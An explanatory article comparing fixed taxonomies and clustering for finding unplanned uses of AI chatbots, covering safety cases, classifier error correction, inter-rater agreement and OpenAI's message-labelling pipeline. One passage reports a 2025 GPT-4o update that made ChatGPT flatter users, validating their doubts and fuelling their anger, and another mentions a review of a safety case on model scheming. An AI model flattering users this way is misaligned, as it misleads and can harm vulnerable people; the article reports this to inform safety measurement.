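# Fixed categories and open-ended discovery for finding new uses of AI systems

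## Why unplanned uses matter and what counts as a new use

A general-purpose AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude accepts almost any request that a person can put into words, so the company that runs it does not decide what people do with it. A *use* is what a person or program is trying to get done with an AI system, and in what setting. Companies have two main ways to learn which uses appear in their *traffic*, the stream of messages and conversations that the system handles. In one, analysts write a list of categories in advance, software labels the traffic with those categories, and the company reports a rate for each. In the other, software groups similar conversations, and analysts look through the groups for uses that nobody had listed.

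Companies have commercial reasons to want to know about unplanned uses of their AI systems. These uses also matter for safety, because every test of a system before release depends on a guess about what people will do with it.

### Safety assessments and the uses they assume

The guess is easiest to find in a safety case, a kind of document that AI developers have borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The operational context is roughly the setting in which people use the model, including who can access it and how. The scope section sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. It includes assumptions about how people will use the system and the uses that the developer rules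 out, such as medical diagnosis in the paper's example.

Suppose testers try a chatbot on 5,000 requests about emails and spreadsheets, and the developer concludes that it is safe enough for adults who want help with office work. Then a tenth of the traffic turns out to come from teenagers looking for company. Even if the tests were faultless, the conclusion does not cover these teenagers. The developer could find this gap only by looking at the traffic, because the testers also assumed that users would be adults who want help with office work when they wrote their requests.

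Older industries have this problem in a milder form. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aviation and nuclear engineering, which have well-specified boundaries and known failure modes, with AI systems, whose risks shift with the context of deployment. Buhl and colleagues concede that the scope of a chatbot open to everyone is so wide that nobody can assess every risk scenario one by one. A developer must either narrow the scope to particular applications or keep checking. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to keep updating the safety case after release, since people may use the system in unexpected ways and real-world information may invalidate the original assessment. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) repeats a point from research on self-driving cars, that a safety case starts from the "world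 as imagined" and engineers must correct it with the "world as observed".

AI developers have been slow to take up this second half of the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on the decision to release, whereas engineers in other fields maintain the document from the start of development until they retire the system. Sometimes the assumption about use is missing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a Google DeepMind document that covered "internal deployment". The reviewers found no full account of which teams would use the model or for what purposes, and could not tell whether the phrase included all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. An assumption this vague is hard to refute, whatever the traffic contains. *Understanding as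 an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that developers write down what lies inside the assured boundary, what counts as environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the safety claim is in force. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A company without a safety case still bases its tests on an assumption about use, but has not had to state it.

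### What OpenAI met with GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, then its main language model, through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to a model and receive its answers. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had studied influence operations, meaning organised campaigns to mislead the public, since its work on earlier models. It therefore first focused its guidelines and detection systems on misleading political content and, for its code-writing model Codex, on malware.

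OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. The company's examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies, both of which had featured less prominently than disinformation in its initial risk assessments. It also admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy.

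The wrong guess had also shaped a safeguard. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of text GPT-3 could produce. A pilot study then found that such caps had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

This is OpenAI's account of its own record, and it contains no counts by type of misuse and no share of traffic, so it does not show whether medical spam was more common than political propaganda. But OpenAI had little reason to invent a failure of foresight, and the account is good evidence that a well-resourced developer can watch for the wrong kinds of misuse even after doing research on the subject.

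### Four things a category can describe

Whether a use is missing from a list depends on whether the list describes subjects ("health"), tasks ("summarising"), kinds of user ("students") or settings ("customer-service chatbot"). Everyday lists of AI uses mix all four, which causes trouble when one conversation fits several categories.

A fifteen-year-old might be playing out a fantasy adventure with a chatbot late in the evening. Her character, a wounded scout, finds a box of ordinary painkillers, and she asks how many the scout can take at once.

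| What the category describes | Question | Where this conversation belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What is it about? | Medicines and doses |
| Task | What does the user want the system to do? | Role-play, with a factual question inside it |
| Kind of user | Who is asking? | A minor |
| Setting | Through what product, and in what circumstances? | A general chat app, at night, with no adult or clinician involved |

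Sorting by subject would group her conversation with those of nurses checking a prescription, while sorting by task would group it with fantasy role-play about fighting dragons. Both labels are correct, but a safety team couldn't tell from either one why the conversation deserves attention, because the risk comes from the combination of subject and task.

Researchers usually classify subject and task separately. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with chatbots change over time, gives each conversation one of nine labels for the user's purpose and one of thirty for its subject area. NIST, the US standards agency, designed its 2024 list of human-AI activities to be independent of subject domain. A conversation may also need several labels within a single dimension. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) allows a conversation more than one user goal, and *Dataset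 Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports task shares that add up to far more than 100%, with role-play in 3.0% to 9.3% of conversations across three public collections and content generation in 57.3% to 79.5%.

The kind of user is harder to establish, because her age is not clear from the sentence about the painkillers. OpenAI estimates age from the account, using signals that include how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user has stated (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). If an account probably belongs to a minor, the company restricts violent, sexual and romantic role-play and depictions of self-harm. Since August 2026 it has also placed such users in a separate version of the product (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). The setting, too, is often found outside the text,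 in the record of which product or program sent the message.

Nine purposes and thirty subjects make 270 combinations, and adding two age groups and three settings brings the total to 1,620. A company that reports rates for each dimension separately can list "medicines", "role-play", "minors" and "chat app" and never notice a use that combines all four.

### Labelling traffic with a fixed list

A *fixed taxonomy* is a list of categories, with definitions, that people write before they label any traffic. A *classifier*, now usually a language model with written instructions, then assigns each message or conversation to a category. For example, it might label "How many of these tablets can I take in a day?" as "health". Anything that doesn't fit goes into a *residual category* such as "other" or "unclear". Fixed taxonomies are attractive because, if the definitions and the classifier stay the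 same, analysts can compare one month with another, and sometimes one company with another. Microsoft and OpenAI have both sorted conversations into work activities from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports samples of about 200,000 conversations with Copilot and a million with ChatGPT.

When a use is uncommon, a classifier's false alarms can outnumber the conversations it correctly identifies. Suppose that 10,000 conversations pass through a chatbot in a day and 200 of them concern medicine doses. The *prevalence* of that category, its true share of traffic, is 2%, but the company doesn't know this and relies on its classifier. The classifier has a *sensitivity* of 90%, which means that it catches 90% of the true members, or 180 of the 200. Its *specificity*, the share of non-members that it correctly leaves out, is 97%, so it wrongly flags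 3% of the other 9,800 conversations, or 294. The company will therefore count 474 dose conversations, or 4.7% of traffic. That is more than twice the real figure, and most of the 474 will be about something else.

Careful human reviewers label a sample to measure the classifier's errors. An analyst can then use these *gold labels* to correct the raw figure for those errors. The corrected figure, stated with its uncertainty, is called a *calibrated rate*.

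The errors also tend to cluster in particular kinds of conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people seeking help with their résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. The same classifiers flagged only 31% of a group of conversations involving unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of those conversations may have broken no rule, so the figure is not strictly a sensitivity, but the paper treats the group as a likely source of missed violations. A sensitivity measured on ordinary health questions would therefore be a poor guide to cases like that of the fifteen-year-old and her scout.

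### Grouping traffic without a list

The other approach begins with the conversations. A language model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. "How much ibuprofen can I take?" might become (0.9, 0.1), "maximum daily dose of a painkiller" (0.8, 0.2), and "write a limerick about a goat" (0.1, 0.9). The first two points are 0.14 apart, although the texts share no words, while the limerick request is 1.13 from the ibuprofen question. *Clustering* groups texts by this closeness, without predefined categories. Given a few hundred dose questions and a few hundred limerick requests, the software would find two clusters, and a person or another model would then read some examples from each and name it. Anthropic's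 tool Clio works roughly this way.

Clustering depends on the analysts' choice of *facet*, the question that the system answers about every conversation. The system then groups conversations by their answers. The conversation about the scout's painkillers is grouped with the other dose questions if the facet is the topic, but with the fantasy adventures if the facet is the task that the user requested. Analysts who never choose the kind of user as a facet may look through thousands of clusters and find none that consists of minors.

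### Three kinds of novelty

A *novel use* is one that has no category in the current taxonomy. It may be new, or it may be an existing use that was overlooked when the taxonomy was written. A listed use that has grown sharply is not novel in this sense, but it can undermine a safety assessment just as much, because the assessment was based on a small amount of that use.

Uses that are new in the world often follow a new capability. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. Tamkin and colleagues ran their clustering tool on a large sample of the resulting conversations because they thought it impossible to anticipate every risk. A fixed taxonomy written the month before would have had no category for the uses people invented, so its classifier would have assigned those conversations to the nearest category or to "other". At best, an analyst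 might have noticed "other" growing.

Overlooked uses are probably more common than new ones. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the tool, includes dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints among its perhaps surprising finds, all of which people pursued long before chatbots. The GPT-3 misuse that OpenAI did not expect, spam for dubious medicines, is also much older than language models. Clustering can reveal both kinds of unlisted use, but it doesn't show when a use began. To tell a new use from an overlooked one, an analyst has to look for it in older traffic, if the company still has it.

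A fixed taxonomy is better than clustering for detecting sharp growth. If a category rises from 1% to 4% of traffic while its definition and classifier stay the same, the growth is clear, provided that somebody is monitoring that category. Clusters are less reliable for this because each new run redraws the boundaries, and a cluster may have grown only because it absorbed a neighbouring one. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) describes a similar problem with taxonomies generated from conversation logs. Each new dataset or platform requires a new taxonomy, which makes it difficult to compare systems.

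OpenAI met this kind of change in 2025. That April, it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. None of its pre-release tests specifically tracked excessive agreement. Advice was already a known use, but its growth increased the harm that a flattering model could do. OpenAI gave no rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether its own measurements had detected the rise.

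Rare uses can escape both methods. A classifier's false alarms may hide them, and Tamkin and colleagues say their tool finds only patterns that recur across many conversations and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Companies also learn of new behaviour in other ways. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. According to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, those emails brought the behaviour to the company's attention.

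## How a fixed taxonomy turns traffic into rates

OpenAI has published enough about how it labels ChatGPT messages for an outsider to trace how a single message is counted in a percentage. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages with a set of written prompts. OpenAI reused those prompts in Signals, a public dataset on ChatGPT use. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI's guide to the method describes version 1.0 of the dataset, which has since reached version 3.0, so some details may have changed.

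### One message through OpenAI's pipeline

Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT, "Priya is four and has a fever. How much ibuprofen can she have?" OpenAI may include the message in its monthly sample of 100,000, which it draws only from consumer accounts whose owners have stated an age of 18 or over. The sample excludes business accounts, and the company warns that the figures probably understate work use. It also excludes teenagers who gave their true age, such as the fifteen-year-old with the wounded scout.

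Software then strips out personal details, in this case the child's name, and no researcher reads the original. A language model receives the cleaned message, some of the conversation before it, and a prompt that lists 24 labels with short definitions and examples. The labels include translation, computer programming, and "health, fitness, beauty or self-care". The model must answer with only one label, which for the ibuprofen question would presumably be the health label.

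OpenAI groups the 24 labels into seven broader topics before publication. Health falls under "Practical Guidance", along with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas, so the question about a feverish child and a request for anniversary present ideas count toward the same published figure. The label also depends on the latest message. If the parent then writes, "Now put that in a note for the babysitter," the new message probably counts as personal writing, which falls under "Writing".

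The model uses three further prompts to label whether a message is part of paid work, whether the user is asking, doing or expressing, and which of 332 O*NET work activities fits best. The first two prompts also instruct the model not to carry out any request in the conversation, since it might otherwise respond to "write me a poem" by writing one. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the research paper, describes a test of the work prompt on an invented conversation that was all about work except for a casual last message. The model answered "not work". One invented case can't show how often this happens, but any system that labels single messages could plausibly have the same weakness.

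The first of two adjustments weights messages by day, because changes to the logging system may have left some days underrepresented in the sample. If a day accounts for 4% of the month's traffic but only 3.2% of the sample, each message from that day counts as 1.25 messages. OpenAI reports that these weights never exceed 1.5 and have little overall effect.

OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can learn much about any single message from the published figures. This technique is called *differential privacy*. Its main setting, epsilon, limits how much one message can change the odds of any published result, and OpenAI sets it at 2. The amount of noise depends on how far one message could move the results. A message can appear in at most 21 of the published breakdowns, with a weight of at most 1.5, so its maximum combined effect is 1.5 × √21, or about 6.87. With these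 settings, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of at most about 25 messages. For a topic with 20,000 messages in the sample, noise of that size disappears when OpenAI rounds the shares to a tenth of a percentage point, but it could change a count of 200 by an eighth.

Sampling error is also small, about a tenth of a percentage point for a topic with a fifth of the traffic. The larger risk is that the classifier puts messages in the wrong category, and neither the weights nor the noise corrects for that. The published share is not a calibrated rate, because it is a weighted, noisy count of labels divided by the total, with no term for the classifier's errors.

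### Tags for rare and risky uses

OpenAI's topic prompt allows one label per message, so the shares add up to 100%. A safety team tracking medical advice, cyberattacks or minors needs tags that can overlap, because a message from a fifteen-year-old asking for a program to break into a school's network belongs under both "cyber" and "minor". The team therefore has to ask the classifier a separate yes-or-no question for each tag and measure its errors tag by tag. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, does this with overlapping labels such as "promotional" and "educational". Overlapping rates can't simply be added. If 1% of messages are about cyberattacks and 1% come from minors, together they make up between 1% and 2% of traffic.

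A topic label has no consequences for the user, but a safety tag may block an answer, send the conversation to a human reviewer or, as with OpenAI's age estimate, move the user to a restricted version of the product. The company therefore decides how readily the classifier should flag a message by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. It might accept many false alarms from a tag that only adds a line of advice to the answer, but it would accept very few from one that closes accounts, and so would miss more real cases. Either choice can be sensible, but the first pushes the count up and the second pushes it down. If the company adjusts the threshold in March, the number of flags will change that month even though users are behaving as before.

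Such tags are also usually rare, which makes the count more fragile.

### Correcting the count

The flags on a category come from two groups of messages. If *p* is the prevalence, the members that the classifier catches make up *p* × sensitivity of all traffic. The non-members that it flags by mistake make up (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). Adding them gives:

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

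Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. The numerator is the flagged share minus the share that would be flagged even if no message belonged to the category. The denominator is the classifier's chance of flagging a member minus its chance of flagging a non-member. In the earlier example of medicine doses, the classifier flagged 4.74% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, which means a false-alarm rate of 3%. The formula gives (4.74 − 3) / (90 − 3), which is 2%, the true figure.

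The size of the correction varies a lot, even among common categories. In *AraCrypto-ML*, it lowers the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) examined 2,977 incident logs from UK police. The model flagged 29.4% of them for signs of mental ill health, and the correction lowers that to 22.9% (95% confidence interval 19.4% to 26.7%). But in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, the estimate only rises from 26.1% to 26.5%.

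*Agent Skills in the Wild* credits that small change mainly to the classifier's high specificity of 94.2%. The better explanation is that two sizeable errors nearly cancelled out. The classifier wrongly flagged about 4.3% of all the add-ons and missed flaws in about 4.6%. With a sensitivity of 82.5%, these errors balance when the true share of flawed add-ons is close to 25%, which happened to be near the actual share. Had only 5% of the add-ons been flawed, the same classifier would have flagged almost 10%.

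For a rare tag there are too few members for the misses to offset the false alarms. Take a classifier that flags 0.8% of traffic and has a sensitivity of 80%. The corrected prevalence depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 non-members | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.88% |
| 99.7% | 3 | 0.63% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 0.38% |
| 99.3% | 7 | 0.13% |
| 99.1% | 9 | −0.13% |

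Two more false alarms per thousand cut the estimate from 0.38% to 0.13%. Another two push it below zero, which is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99.5%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only from 0.38% to 0.43%.

The company has to estimate the specificity from gold labels. Suppose careful reviewers check 1,000 messages that don't belong to the category and find that the classifier flagged five of them. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity then runs from about 98.8% to 99.8%, and the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.8%. The reviewers would need to check about 19,000 such messages to estimate the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point.

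*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, describes this problem. At a prevalence near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. The study therefore applies the correction only to reports that a first stage had already selected, 78% of which were true cases. This makes the arithmetic stable, but the error rates then describe only the selected reports, so they can't be used to estimate how many cases the first stage missed.

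A published estimate should include the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this. The study used a language model to judge whether items in different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and compared its answers with 164 labelled pairs. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then redrew the papers and the error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the formula each time and used the spread of the results as the confidence interval. A specificity of 91 out of 94 is adequate when similar pairs are common, but it would give a negative prevalence estimate for a tag with a flagged share of 0.8%.

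### When the traffic changes

Sensitivity is measured only on members of a category and specificity only on non-members, so neither changes merely because the category grows. Suppose questions about medicine doses double from 2% to 4% of traffic. The classifier will flag 6.5% of traffic instead of 4.7%, and the formula will correct this to 4% using the old error rates. A company can therefore reuse its gold labels for a while.

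Calibrated rates are different from calibrated scores. Many classifiers give each message a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are calibrated, about 70% of the messages that score 0.7 belong to the category. A calibrated score helps a safety team decide what to do about an individual message. An analyst can also average the scores to estimate prevalence, but scores that were calibrated on last year's traffic stop being calibrated when the category becomes more or less common. For example, if a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, about 77% of the messages it flags are true members when the prevalence is 2%. If the prevalence falls to 0.38%, only 38% are, even though the classifier's error rates have not changed.

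The corrected rate becomes inaccurate when the content of the category changes. If half of the 4% is plain questions about doses and half is questions inside role-play, and the classifier catches 90% of the plain ones but only 30% of the others, its sensitivity falls to 60%. It will then flag 5.3% of traffic. The formula, still using the old sensitivity of 90%, gives a rate of 2.6%, so the company would report modest growth even though the category had doubled.

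A change among the non-members can make a category appear to grow. If a popular new fantasy game brings in many conversations about healing potions and specificity falls from 97% to 96%, the company will report a rise in dose questions from 2% to 3.1%, although their real share is unchanged. This can happen without any new kind of use, if an existing kind of message that the classifier often confuses with dose questions becomes more common. For a rare tag, a much smaller drop in specificity would distort the rate as much, as the step from 99.5% to 99.3% shows.

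*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses this assumption for language models that grade other models' answers. Analysts can reuse a grading model's error rates for a new set of answers only if those rates stay the same. The paper also considers PPI++, a method that uses gold labels from the answers under study. It starts from the rate in the gold sample and adjusts it by the difference between the shares the classifier flags in the whole set and in the sample. Suppose human reviewers put 2.0% of a random sample of this month's messages in a category, while the classifier flags 4.5% of that sample and 4.7% of all traffic. In the simplest version of the method, the estimate is 2.0 + (4.7 − 4.5), or 2.2%. This guards against changes in content, but the company has to pay for new gold labels for each new estimate. If the category is rare, a random sample of 1,000 messages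 might contain only four that belong to it.

### How researchers check their classifiers

OpenAI's privacy rules barred the researchers from reading the messages in their own sample, so they tested the prompts on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the model categorised these accurately and that the researchers also compared its results with human classifications. Thoughtful Technologist, citing the paper, is more critical and puts the WildChat sample at 149 conversations. That is enough to expose gross errors in large categories, but Chatterji and colleagues found that three topics made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. If WildChat had the same mix, only about 30 of the 149 would belong to all the other topics together, and a category with 2% of traffic would have about three.

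Researchers usually summarise such a check with *kappa*, a measure of how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers sort messages into two equally common categories at random, they will agree on half of them. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This version, Cohen's kappa, compares two sets of labels, while Fleiss's kappa handles three or more reviewers. According to Thoughtful Technologist, the human reviewers of the WildChat sample had a kappa of 0.46 on conversation topic and 0.13 on interaction quality. Their agreement on topic was moderate, but the kappa for quality means they had hardly any shared idea of what they were judging.

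*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) did somewhat better with a larger test. It classified 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024 as schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care, leisure or unclear. A language model first summarised what each user's conversations revealed about them, then used that summary to label each conversation. This raised accuracy a good deal, because a question about photosynthesis may be homework, lesson planning or curiosity, and the user's other questions often show which.

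To test the classifier, the two researchers labelled 756 new conversations without seeing the model's answers. They agreed on 69.8%, for a Fleiss's kappa of 0.605. Adding the model as a third reviewer left kappa almost unchanged at 0.603. (The paper's text gives 0.605 for all three reviewers, but its table lists that value for the two humans.) On the conversations they had used to develop the classifier, the researchers' kappa was 0.852, so definitions that seem clear on familiar examples may be much less clear on new ones.

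Daepp and Slaughter conclude that the model is at least as reliable as a second human reviewer, but the evidence is mixed. The model agreed with one researcher on 73.8% of the conversations, more often than the two researchers agreed with each other, but it agreed with the other researcher on only 64.8%. Its kappa against the human consensus was 0.743, but that comparison includes only the conversations that both researchers labeled the same way, which were presumably the easier ones.

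Shortening a list of categories doesn't necessarily make people agree much more on how to apply it. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people labelled 100 requests for advice. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 with 25 topics and 0.72 with seven. The model agreed with them less, with a kappa of 0.55 to 0.57 for 25 topics and about 0.61 for seven.

An average can also hide a category with many errors. A later paper about India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), tested the division into asking, doing and expressing on about 50 conversations per country. The classifier did well on the first two. It found 78% of the conversations that a human had labelled "expressing", but only 35% of the conversations it gave that label had the same label from the human, so it counted more than twice as many as the human did. The paper treats the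 published share for that category as a noisy upper bound. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reused prompts from earlier ChatGPT research and ran no manual check of its own because other researchers had already validated them. That saves work, but error rates can differ between populations, and the study cannot detect such a difference in its own data.

The choice of test conversations affects the result too. Researchers often include extra examples of rare categories because a random sample would have too few. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two people checked a classifier that judged whether a conversation had completed the user's task, using a sample with equal numbers of its three labels. They agreed with the classifier on 52% and 39% of the conversations. After reweighting the sample to match real traffic, the researchers estimated agreement across the whole collection at 72% and 81%.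 *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that if posts that reach many people on online platforms are also harder to label, error rates from a convenient set of test posts will mislead, and so will any correction that uses them. The paper recommends drawing the test posts by the same random procedure, and with the same weights, as the sample that produces the rate.

### What human disagreement does to a rate

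Kappa can be low even when reviewers almost always agree. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, asked reviewers whether automatically assigned topics were appropriate, and they mostly said yes. Raw agreement on the study's yes-or-no questions ranged from 76% to 96%, yet kappa for topics was only 0.365 on posts and 0.160 on comments. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every answer is "yes", so a few disagreements lower it sharply. Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high for a rare tag, since two reviewers could agree 99% of the time without ever flagging the same message.

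Kappa also doesn't measure how far a disagreement will shift the rate. If two reviewers check the same 1,000 messages for signs of a cyberattack, and each flags ten messages with five in common, kappa is 0.49 and both put the rate at 1%. If one instead flags ten and the other flags the same ten plus ten more, kappa rises to 0.66, but their rates are 1% and 2%. Disagreements tend to cancel out in the rate when they go in both directions, but not when one reviewer is consistently stricter than the other.

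*AraCrypto-ML* measured this effect on real data. The corrected share of educational posts is 19.5% using the agreed gold labels, 12.7% using only the first reviewer's labels, and 24.0% using only the second's. The first reviewer chose "other/unclear" much more often, for 144 posts against 77 in the gold labels. The posts, the classifier and the formula are the same in all three calculations. A confidence interval based on one set of gold labels would miss this difference because it covers only sampling error. A company that changed reviewers between two reports could publish a fall from 24.0% to 12.7% without any change in what people wrote.

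## Where an unlisted use goes in a fixed taxonomy

The stricter reviewer in *AraCrypto-ML* often used the residual category, "other/unclear", but an unlisted use may also end up in a listed category. If someone asks a chatbot how to earn money from short videos and the taxonomy has no category for earning money online, the classifier may label the request "other" or pick the nearest listed category, such as how-to advice. Because people pursue the same aim through many kinds of request, the classifier may also scatter their messages over several categories. The outcome depends partly on how users phrase their requests and partly on how the company words its instructions to the classifier.

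### What OpenAI's prompts allow

OpenAI's topic prompt has two labels for messages that fit nowhere else. The model should answer "unclear" if it can't tell what the user wants, and "other" if the request is clear but matches nothing on the list. The ordinary labels each come with several sample messages, but "other" has only a note in brackets that such cases "should be pretty rare". This puts a guess about the traffic into the instructions for measuring it. A model that follows the note will probably stretch "how-to advice" to cover the question about short videos before it uses "other". OpenAI presumably wanted to stop the model from labelling every imperfect fit "other", which would have left little to report.

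David Deming, who co-wrote the original ChatGPT study, describes its 24 topics as "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive" in the newsletter forklightning. Any list that ends in "other" is exhaustive, so every message gets a label, but the label may not give any useful information about the message.

The prompt for O*NET work activities is stricter. It requires the model to choose one of 332 intermediate work activities (IWAs) and includes the instruction "Do not make up new IWAs or descriptions". The prompt is inconsistent about requests that match none of them. One passage lets the model return an unknown option for messages unrelated to any activity, but a later one reserves that option, under the name "Unclear", for messages that are unclear or ambiguous. A clear request for a new kind of work may therefore end up as "Unclear" or under the nearest listed activity, and neither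 label would show that the work was new. The prompt's examples show how loose a match can be. "French revolution causes" counts as research into historical or social issues, although it probably comes from a pupil doing homework. A greeting followed by a question about the weather gets the unknown option, on the grounds that the user isn't trying to accomplish any of the activities. According to *Where can AI be used?*, Microsoft also maps each Copilot conversation to the "best-fitting" activity, which may still be a poor fit.

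OpenAI's published data contain a category called "Other IWA", in which the company groups rare activities from the list for privacy and robustness. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 activities, about half of those in the prompt. "Other IWA" therefore shows listed kinds of work that few people bring to ChatGPT, not new kinds of work.

A catch-all category can also have an ordinary name. OpenAI's prompt defines "expressing" as messages that neither ask for information nor request a task, so the category includes every message that isn't "asking" or "doing", even those that have little to do with feelings.

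People also stretch categories to fit unlisted uses. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026), two researchers sorted students' reports of how they had used language models in their coursework. The researchers first filed requests to find specific information in an assigned paper under "Clarifying Concepts", a broad category for questions about course material. Low agreement between the two led them to revise their definitions, and they gave these requests their own category, "Information Extraction".

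### How 0.6% of traffic disappears

If messages about earning money online grew from nothing to 0.6% of ChatGPT's traffic, they would number about 15 million a day at 2025 volumes. That figure is scaled from Deming's 2025 estimate that tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day.

The classifier might put a third of the requests about earning money online under how-to advice ("How do I get paid for short videos?"), a third under personal writing ("Write a profile for my freelance page") and a third under specific information ("Which survey sites pay in rupees?"). In the published data, Practical Guidance, Writing and Seeking Information would each gain 0.2 percentage points. The shares of these topics change by much more than that for other reasons. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that Writing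 fell from 34.1% to 21.4% in 26 months, an average of about half a point a month.

The visible change could be smaller than 0.2 points, because shares have to add up to 100%. If the new messages add to existing traffic, every older use shrinks as a share of the total. Practical Guidance, which was at 28.1% in September 2026, would fall to 27.93% and then gain 0.2 points, for a total of 28.13%. After rounding, the published figure would still be 28.1%.

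A bigger sample doesn't solve this. OpenAI now classifies 1 million messages a month instead of 100,000, which cuts the margin of sampling error for a topic with a quarter of the traffic from about 0.27 points to less than 0.09. The company can therefore detect a shift of 0.2 points, but it can't tell from the shift what caused it.

The same messages would be easier to notice if they all got the same label. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how-to instructions, lists the 2025 shares for OpenAI's detailed labels. How-to advice had 8.5%, and would rise to about 9.0% if it absorbed all of the new use, which would look like growing demand for advice. "Other / Unknown" had 4.1% and would rise to 4.7%, an increase of a seventh, which might lead an analyst to check what was in it. However, the prompt discourages the model from using that label.

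### The same conversations, labelled and clustered

In their study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella applied OpenAI's list and a clustering method to the same conversations. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a platform where people do small online jobs for pay. Each participant exported their complete ChatGPT history, and a script on their own device removed names and contact details before the upload. The resulting dataset contains 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

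A language model gave each conversation one of the 24 labels, using OpenAI's published prompt and the first five exchanges. Separately, the researchers clustered each country's conversations into 36 to 53 topics. Two language models drafted and checked the cluster names, and the researchers reviewed them.

The labels made the four countries look much like the rest of the world. Practical Guidance had 28.8% of conversations, Seeking Information 22.0%, Writing 21.5% and Technical Help 8.5%. The clusters were more distinctive:

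| Cluster | Share of conversations | Closest of OpenAI's 24 labels | Published as part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | Brazil 9.2%, India 8.0% | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Practical Guidance |
| Urdu–English translation | Pakistan 7.2% | Translation | Writing |
| Current affairs | Nigeria 7.0% | Specific information | Seeking Information |
| Self-reflection and emotional conversations | Brazil 5.5% | Relationships and personal reflection | Self-expression |
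| Online earning | Pakistan 5.9%, India 5.7% | None | No single topic |
| Religious questions | Prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan | None | No single topic |

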